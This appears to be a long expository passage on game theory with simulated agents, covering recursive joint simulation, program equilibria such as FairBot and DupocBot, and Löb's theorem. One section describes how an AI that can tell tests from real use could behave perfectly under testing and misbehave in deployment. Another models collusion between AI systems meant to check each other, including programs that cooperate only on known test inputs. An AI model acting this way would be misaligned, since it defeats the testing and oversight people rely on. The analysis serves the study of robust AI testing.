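Setting n = 0 gives the chance that a player is real, which is 1 − p. This doesn't depend on m, so at p = 0.99 a player should assign a 1% chance to being real whether it has seen no results or 500. In the repeated game, 1 − p is also the chance that the current round is the last. Generalised thirding and generalised double halfing both give this probability, so their supporters will agree about how to play.

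A third rule, generalised single halfing, gives a different answer. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) traces it to a 2001 paper by David Lewis. The rule gives each possible history its original probability and divides that among all the moments in the history, including moments the player can rule out. Suppose that a fair coin decides whether a game lasts one round or two, and a player learns that this is round 1. Round 1 gets all of the short game's probability but only half of the long game's, so the rule makes the short game twice as likely as the long one and gives a 1/3 chance of another round. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer find this unnatural, because the player remembers everything and nothing that has happened so far is evidence about the coin.

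The difference can affect play. If p is 0.99, a single halfer who has seen no results thinks it is about 21% likely to be real, which is low enough that it cooperates under grim trigger. If p is 0.5, that probability rises to 72% and the single halfer defects. A single halfer cooperates under grim trigger only if p is at least about 0.8, rather than 0.5. But single halfers would reason the same way in an ordinary repeated game that ends at random, so the case counts against the rule more than against the equivalence.

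### Changing probabilities and limited budgets

The chance of another simulation need not stay the same. Suppose that an overseer has to pull a lever for every simulation and gradually loses patience. Let pₜ be the probability that another simulation follows once t have started. The probability that exactly t simulations run is then

p₀ × p₁ × … × pₜ₋₁ × (1 − pₜ).

This is also the weight of round t + 1 in the equivalent repeated game, so the game is still repeated, but its discount factor is no longer constant. The only requirement is that the chain is certain to end eventually. A player who has seen t results should assign probability 1 − pₜ to being real. Grim trigger can therefore sustain cooperation at every stage only if the overseer remains at least 50% likely to pull the lever again, however many times they have already pulled it.

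If the simulation budget is limited, the equivalent repeated game has a fixed last round. For example, if each of the first three simulations runs with probability 0.8 and there is never a fourth, the repeated game has four rounds with weights 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who has seen three results knows it is not in a simulation and defects, and backward induction then rules out cooperation in every earlier round.

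The same argument applies to any known limit, even one the device rarely reaches. With p = 0.99 and a limit of 1,000 simulations, the device would reach it only about once in 23,000 runs, but in theory the limit still removes all cooperation. Every real computer has some limit. The usual objections to backward induction apply here too, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee cooperation on a machine whose limit everyone knows.

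Even a small budget can help in other games. In 1985, Benoit and Krishna proved a version of the folk theorem for some games with a known last round. These games have several equilibria, so players can reward or punish earlier conduct by choosing among them in the last round.

Chicken is such a game. Suppose the device runs one simulation with probability 1/2 and never runs a second. Drivers who have seen no result swerve. If they see a simulation in which both swerved, they play the equilibrium in which each swerves with probability 2/3, which gives each an expected payoff of about 4.67. If only one driver went straight in the simulation, that driver swerves while the other goes straight, and so gets 2.

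A driver who has seen no result is equally likely to be real or simulated. Swerving is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 4.67, or about 5.33. Going straight is worth ½ × 7 + ½ × 2 = 4.5. Both drivers therefore swerve and expect about 5.33, more than the 5 they would get from the signalling device in the earlier example. If the simulation were certain to run, neither going straight nor swerving in it would earn anything, because all the weight would be on the last round.

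### What happens when players can tell

All of this requires that the players can't tell the simulations from reality. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) illustrates this condition with a single agent chosen to manage a user's money. The agent's payoff is 1 if it invests the money and 3 if it steals it. The user first tests the agent in one simulation. If the agent steals there, it never gets the money and its payoff is 0.

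An agent that can't tell the test from reality has to steal with the same probability s in both. It passes the test with probability 1 − s, so its expected payoff is

(1 − s) × (1 + 2s).

The agent's expected payoff is highest at s = 1/4, where it equals 9/8. The agent then fails the test a quarter of the time and steals in a quarter of the cases where it passes, so it steals the user's real money only about 19% of the time. An agent that can tell the test from reality invests in the test, steals in reality and gets 3.

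If real players in the Prisoner's Dilemma always knew that they were real, they would always defect, even if the simulated players cooperated. Cooperation can survive if real players only occasionally find out. Suppose that each real player independently has a 10% chance of noticing a flaw that never occurs in simulations, and defects if they notice it. Players who notice nothing then have even more reason to think that they are simulated, so at p = 0.99 they still cooperate. Both players miss the flaw 81% of the time and get 3 each. The average payoff is 2.89 once the cases in which one or both notice it are included.

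Watching more simulations doesn't reveal such leaks. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about safety tests for AI systems in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. If a system with bad aims is likely enough to see an unmistakable sign that it is in use, its best strategy may be to behave perfectly whenever it sees no sign. It then passes every test, however many are run. The system may also have several kinds of opportunity to misbehave, and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) points out that an agent might behave well in one scenario just to reach another in which it hopes to act badly.

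A player can suspect that it is in a simulation without being able to tell whether it is. One language-model agent in *Trilemma* (2026) wrote of its task, "This is a constructed simulation". This suspicion is compatible with the device, which relies on players having it both in simulations and in reality.

### Whether such simulations are possible

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer distinguish between the objection that indistinguishable simulations are impossible in principle and the objection that nobody could build them in practice. Someone might raise the first objection because they think a simulated mind would not be conscious. A conscious player could then tell from its own experience that it was real.

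They reply that this argument may apply to people, but it is hard to see how it applies to a program. A program runs on the same kind of hardware whether or not it is in a simulation, and a simulation could in principle supply the same stream of bits through which it learns about its surroundings. Even someone who believes that advanced, conscious AI could always tell the difference must accept that many simpler programs can't. Developers already test such programs in simulations, and could easily write one that takes into account the chance that it is being tested.

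A program could know exactly how the device works, who built it and how many simulations it tends to run, and still not know which copy it is. This uncertainty is also narrower than the sceptic's uncertainty about whether our whole world is a simulation, because a person who found out that it was would have to revise most of their beliefs about the world.

The strength of the practical objection depends on how much contact the players have with the world. In the paper's clearest example, Alice and Bob are each willing to give to a charity if the other does, but each worries that the other will give nothing. They authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on behalf of each of them. Each sends her a program that takes a list of earlier donations and returns an amount. Cecile runs the two programs through the recursive procedure and donates the amounts they return at the top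 level.

Suppose Alice and Bob each value every dollar the charity receives at 60 cents, whoever gives it. If both give $100,000, each gains 0.6 × 200,000 − 100,000 = $20,000. If only Bob gives, Alice gains $60,000 without spending anything, so neither would give in the ordinary one-shot game. With the device, both can send programs that give the full amount unless an earlier donation was lower. If Alice's program gave nothing at some stage, she would gain 60,000 × (1 − p) dollars on average, because Bob's program would also give nothing at every later stage. If p is at least 2/3, this is no more than the $20,000 she gains when both give.

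The programs can't tell whether they are real, because they receive only the list, and they don't need any beliefs about being simulated. Alice and Bob do the strategic thinking when they choose the programs, and the theorem applies to them because each program's output depends only on earlier results. For programs this simple, the condition is about their inputs, so Cecile can meet it by keeping her computer secure.

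This requirement would be much harder to meet if the programs had to make the payments themselves from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts. Cecile would then need convincing copies of the banks' systems, including any information the programs could look up there. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer leave this difficulty for future work. They suggest asking whether, for a given task, some agent is both advanced enough to do it and simple enough to simulate convincingly. They would also like agents to be able to prove to others that they won't notice any difference between simulation and reality.

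### A shared history and a shared concern for reality

The players watch the simulations together, so both see the same history and each knows that the other sees it. Agents who only imagine earlier rounds can end up with different histories. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) contrasts joint simulation with arrangements in which only one player simulates the other, or each can simulate the other separately.

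However, the players need a third party they both trust to provide the shared list. If Bob ran the device himself, he could show Alice a false history of cooperation, or secretly arrange for the chain to stop where he wanted. Cryptography might replace the third party by letting the players run the simulation jointly, so that neither would learn anything if either departed from the procedure.

Simulated players also have to care about reality rather than their own simulated payoffs. A simulated player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 instead of 3 in its own game, but lowers the real payoff from 3 to 1. If it gave its own game more weight than reality, it would defect. Elga assumes the opposite in a 2004 paper, where Dr Evil has to surrender because he may be a copy whose captors will torture him if he doesn't. That threat doesn't work on someone who cares only about reality. Kovařík,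 Oesterheld and Conitzer take no position on whether virtual worlds matter, but think that an AI agent's designer would naturally tell it to care only about the real world.

### Consent and unfair outcomes

The folk theorem allows bad equilibria as well as good ones. Even with the device, permanent defection remains an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In chicken, a driver can always get at least 2 by swerving, so for high p there is an equilibrium where both drivers average only 2.5. Without the device, they could each get 4.67 in the equilibrium where both randomise.

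Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer expect the device to help in practice because players would play the ordinary game by default and would have to choose to use the device. To use it, each player has to hand its decision to a program that the device can simulate, and nobody is likely to do this without expecting to gain. So players who know what they would get by default should use the device only to reach an equilibrium that is better for all of them.

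This argument concerns a single decision made before the game starts. If the players had to agree before each further simulation, they would decide without yet knowing how many levels lay below them, so they would be absentminded. Thirders and halfers could then disagree about what to do.

Consent also doesn't make the outcome fair. Suppose Ann adopts a version of grim trigger in which she defects and Bob has to cooperate whenever the number of results they have seen is divisible by 10, including zero. Otherwise both cooperate, and any departure leads to permanent defection. At p = 0.99, the real game is one of Ann's turns to defect about 10.5% of the time, so Ann averages about 3.21 and Bob about 2.69. Bob has reason to agree because he would get only 1 in the ordinary game. For the same reason, he might agree to get 1.5 while Ann gets 4.

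If Bob can insist on a different pattern before he agrees, they have to bargain, and each may try to commit first. The device lets them carry out almost any bargain that leaves both better off, but it doesn't determine which one they reach. If they fail to agree and send programs that require incompatible patterns, each program will treat the other's first unexpected move as a betrayal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both would then almost always get a payoff of 1, the same as without the device.

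## Agents that simulate or prove things about each other separately

The joint-simulation device shows both players the same earlier results. Programs can also cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma without a shared device, because they are copies of each other or because they read, run or prove things about each other's code. Only some of these methods amount to a repeated game. One can tell which by asking whether the players have a history to respond to, whether a move can influence a later one, and whether the case for cooperating depends on a disputed decision theory.

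### Playing against a copy

Douglas Hofstadter calls the twins' reason to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma "superrationality". In *49*, an interview with Filan (2026), Oesterheld remarks that people find it hard to tell how similar an opponent is to them, even if the opponent is their brother. But it is normal to have several copies of a computer program.

Two copies that play once have no history, and neither one's move affects the other's. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* describes the link between their choices as direct but non-causal. So the argument persuades only people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem.

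Unlike the usual reason to cooperate in repeated games, a superrational player's reason to cooperate with a copy is the same in the last round of a 100-round game as in the first, so backward induction cannot start.

### Programs that read each other's code

In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then makes a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so no player can gain by submitting a different program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces the idea to a 1984 paper by Preston McAfee and takes its definition from Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work.

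The program CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 3 each. Any other program gets at most 1 against CliqueBot, so both players submitting CliqueBot is a program equilibrium.

Tennenholtz extended this idea to a folk theorem for games played once. It covers every combination of payoffs that the players could produce by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least the minimum the others can force on them. A one-shot game can therefore have many of the outcomes of a repeated game. A player who submits a different program changes what the opponent's program reads, and so what it does. This is ordinary causal influence, which a causal decision theorist can accept. But the players have to commit to their programs, because a player who could change moves after the programs had run would defect.

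CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares text. Two CliqueBots defect on each other if one has an extra space in its code, or if one is written as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate" and the other as "if they are the same, cooperate; otherwise defect". Looser comparisons are easy to fool. Oesterheld tells Filan about an early tournament in which programs looked for particular words in each other's code. As he remembers it, the winner contained those words but defected.

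### Running the opponent and copying its move

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) instead proposes a program that responds to the opponent's behaviour. This program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies that program's move.

Suppose Ann and Bob both submit this program with ε = 0.05. In one possible run, Ann's program simulates Bob's, which simulates Ann's, which cooperates outright. Bob's simulated program copies that move, and Ann's real program copies it in turn. Bob's real program runs a separate chain of simulations, which may be much longer or shorter. Each chain ends with probability 1, after 19 simulations on average, and every program in it cooperates. Without the 5% chance of cooperating outright, the programs would simulate each other forever.

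If Bob's program always defects, Ann's program cooperates only when it does so outright, with probability ε. Bob's expected payoff is

5ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε,

which is less than 3 if ε is below 0.5. With ε = 0.05, it is 1.20.

Occasional defection is harder to deter. If Bob's program defects with probability q, Ann's program defects with probability (1 − ε)q, and Bob's expected payoff works out to

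3 + q × (2 − (1 − ε)(3 + q)).

With ε = 0.4, a program that always defects gets 2.6, but one that defects a sixth of the time gets about 3.02. Whenever ε is above 1/3, defecting with a small enough probability q gets more than never defecting, so the program is a best reply to itself only if ε is at most 1/3.

Tit-for-tat also needs a discount factor of at least 2/3 to sustain cooperation. Oesterheld notes that both strategies start by cooperating and then copy the opponent's behaviour from the "last round", which in the program game is a simulation. A simulated defection causes the program running the simulation to defect, so one move can influence a later one. As with joint simulation, this cooperation comes from something close to repetition and doesn't depend on how one resolves Newcomb's problem.

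### What separate simulations miss

The ε-grounded FairBot sees only one move by the opponent, so it can't follow a strategy that depends on a longer history. The players' chains also have different lengths, so two players who wanted to take turns exploiting each other could not tell whose turn it was. For example, the real game might be round 3 in Ann's chain and round 8 in Bob's. With the joint device, both would count the same number of results.

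A third player creates another difficulty, because each program can now simulate two others. With ε = 0.05, each program simulates both with probability 95%, so it starts 1.9 simulations on average, and each of those starts 1.9 more. Cooper and colleagues show that such a process usually never ends, and in this case it stops only about 5% of the time.

Their solution is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε, which gives the number of earlier rounds. If the count is zero, it moves immediately. Otherwise it simulates every program in each earlier round by running them on the same sequence with some numbers removed from the start. For instance, if the fourth number is the first one below ε, every program simulates three earlier rounds and then moves. A simulated program can't determine how many rounds come after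 its own.

All the programs now see the same history, and Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players. They describe their programs as roughly a decentralised version of the joint-simulation device. The players no longer need someone to run the device, but they need a shared source of random numbers and each other's true code. A program could still use private random numbers to make its real move differ from its simulated ones, so the others can punish any program that uses private random numbers. If the programs store results instead of recomputing them, the expected running time is manageable.

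Without shared randomness, the folk theorem fails for programs that learn about their opponents only by running them. In the paper's counterexample, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who defects alone takes 14 and leaves the others nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, all three get 9 whatever the third does, but one pirate hiring a lawyer alone can't stop a defector. With shared randomness, the other two can deter defection by threatening to hire a lawyer together.

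Suppose instead that each program has its own random numbers and uses them to run its simulations. The first pirate submits a program that defects on three quarters of random sequences. She can design it so that each of the other two sees her defect either in all of that pirate's simulations or in none. Each sees her defect with probability 3/4, independently of the other and of what she really does. They therefore both hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time, and she gets 10.75 on average. If they punish her by defecting instead, she gets about 10.66. Either way she does better than by cooperating.

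Separate random numbers matter less when each player's choice adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others choose. The punishments then add up, so the punishers don't have to coordinate. Cooper and colleagues use this to prove a folk theorem without shared randomness or correlated play.

### Cooperation from a proof

The original FairBot, which Mihály Bárász and co-authors studied in 2014, searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, rather than simulating the opponent. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need a proof about the other before it can cooperate.

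The two FairBots cooperate, as *Math for AI safety* explains. Let P be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If P is provable, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates. Peano arithmetic can verify this reasoning, so it proves "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem, it also proves P, so both FairBots find the proofs they need. The five-and-ten agent takes the worse bill because of the same kind of self-fulfilling proof.

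The FairBots have no earlier game to draw on, neither program waits for the other's move, and nothing corresponds to a discount factor. A player who submitted a defecting program would still be worse off, because the opponent's FairBot would find no proof of cooperation, assuming arithmetic proves only true statements about the programs. As with CliqueBot, the change of program causes the opponent to defect, so a causal decision theorist can also accept this reason to cooperate.

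The two kinds of FairBot can also cooperate with each other, according to Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). If the ε-grounded FairBot provably cooperates, then the proof-based FairBot cooperates, and so does the ε-grounded one, whether it copies this move or cooperates outright. As before, it follows by Löb's theorem that both cooperate. So the players don't have to agree in advance on whether to simulate or to prove.

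*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes how researchers lost this use of Löb's theorem when they moved from proofs to logical inductors and similar tools. One replacement, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the probability that the opponent cooperates. But NicerBot is not a best response to itself. If the margin is 0.05, an opponent can defect 5% of the time and NicerBot will still always cooperate, which gives the opponent 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.10 instead of 3. The ε-grounded FairBot avoids this because it is less likely to cooperate if there is any chance that the opponent defects.

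### Proofs of limited length

FairBot's search may never end, so a practical version must stop after checking all proofs of up to k symbols. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study this version, called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Andrew Critch had proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded searches, which implies that two DupocBots cooperate if k is large enough, but he had assumed that the proof system could check its own proofs efficiently.

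Duclaux and colleagues use Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols for the players' actions, and prove a weaker efficiency property that is still sufficient. They formalized their results in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, in about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents. Readers have to trust Lean and an existing library of logic, as well as ten definitions that fix what the theorems mean, but they don't have to trust the agents' proofs.

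The table shows outcomes for four of the programs when k is large. C means cooperate, D means defect, and the row program's move is listed first. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") is DupocBot with the two actions swapped.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| Always defect | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
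| DupocBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C |
| CupodBot | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D |

Two CupodBots defect on each other although each cooperates by default. The Löbian argument showing that two DupocBots cooperate also works with cooperation and defection swapped, because neither program refers to payoffs. Löb's theorem therefore explains how the programs' expectations about each other can be self-confirming, but it doesn't favour cooperation. The players get cooperation by choosing DupocBot, because cooperation is the self-confirming outcome for that program.

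The outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot had been an open problem. The paper solves it by swapping the symbols for the two actions throughout every proof. The swap keeps each valid proof valid and the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it must defect while CupodBot cooperates, for every k. DupocBot defects despite CupodBot's cooperation because no proof of that cooperation is short enough.

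The work also corrects a claim by Critch and two co-authors about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent defects". They had stated that this program cooperates with one that always cooperates, but for large k it defects against every opponent. If it finds a proof, it defects, so the condition "I cooperate" is false and the "if" sentence is true. By Löb's theorem, a proof therefore exists.

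The theorem shows that two DupocBots cooperate when k is large enough, but it doesn't give the threshold, and *Math for AI safety* lists finding an explicit one as an open problem. In other cases, the outcome depends on how hard it is to prove that a search fails. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. For two copies with the same limit k, the second proof has to show that a search of length k finds nothing. That proof would have to fit in about k symbols, and it would also show that the system has no proof of a contradiction of about that length. Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists. If it does, the two PrudentBots cooperate, and otherwise they defect.

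### When programs see only part of each other

To find out which programs players would choose, Duclaux and colleagues made a library of eight, including the four above. They found some equilibria with full cooperation, some with full defection, and one in which both players cooperate 11/18 of the time. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DupocBot at least a ninth of the time. They also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. Every population that started from a random mixture ended up cooperating. With a different library of ten programs, 97.5% of populations did. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium throughout, so these figures are evidence only about these small libraries.

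In a further experiment, the programs received only a probability distribution over which program the opponent might be. A program cooperated if the total probability of opponents it would knowingly cooperate with reached a threshold. With a threshold of 80% and signals about behaviour, full cooperation was impossible when the signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48% it became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. With a threshold of 50%, signals that removed 14% of the uncertainty were enough.

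The kind of information players have about each other's programs also affects whether they can cooperate. Suppose each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but makes any move the player likes in the actual game. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the pure equilibria then have the same outcomes as those of the ordinary game, so the Prisoner's Dilemma ends in mutual defection. For instance, if the opponent sees only how a program behaves on known test inputs, a player can submit one that cooperates on those inputs and defects on all others. The paper uses mutual cooperation to model collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other, so it presents less transparency as a possible safeguard.

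### When only one side simulates

If only one player simulates the other, there is no endless recursion, but this doesn't lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who sees the other's move and then chooses freely will defect. The ε-grounded FairBot avoids this problem only because its code commits it to copying the opponent's move.

One-sided simulation helps when the player who runs it would like to cooperate with a trustworthy opponent. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which an investor can keep $3 or send it to a partner. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and the partner either keeps everything or returns $4. Without simulation, the partner would keep everything, so she sends nothing. If she runs the partner's program once and sends the money only if the program returns $4 in that run, the partner does best to keep everything a quarter of the time, like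 the agent in the last section that manages a user's money. She then gets $3 on average, the same as if she had kept the money. If she runs the program twice, with independent random numbers, and requires it to return $4 both times, the partner does best with a program that always returns $4. She then gets $4 and he gets $2.

In 2023, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and see the move they will make. Suppose simulating the partner costs the investor 30 cents. If he were always fair, she would save the 30 cents and send the money without checking, which would tempt him to keep it. In one equilibrium, she simulates him two thirds of the time before deciding whether to send the money and otherwise sends it unchecked, while he is greedy 10% of the time. She averages $3.60 and he averages $2. The only history is a single simulated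 choice, and the partner has reason to be fair because that choice can determine whether he receives the money.

The simulation in Elga's Dr Evil case is also one-sided, but Dr Evil's surroundings look the same whether he is the original or the copy his enemies threaten to torture. The argument for surrendering involves no earlier rounds and doesn't require taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because if he is the copy, surrendering prevents the torture. The argument depends on how likely he should think it is that he is the copy. The investor's test, unlike this threat, also works on an agent that cares only about the real world, because a greedy move in the simulation costs it real money.
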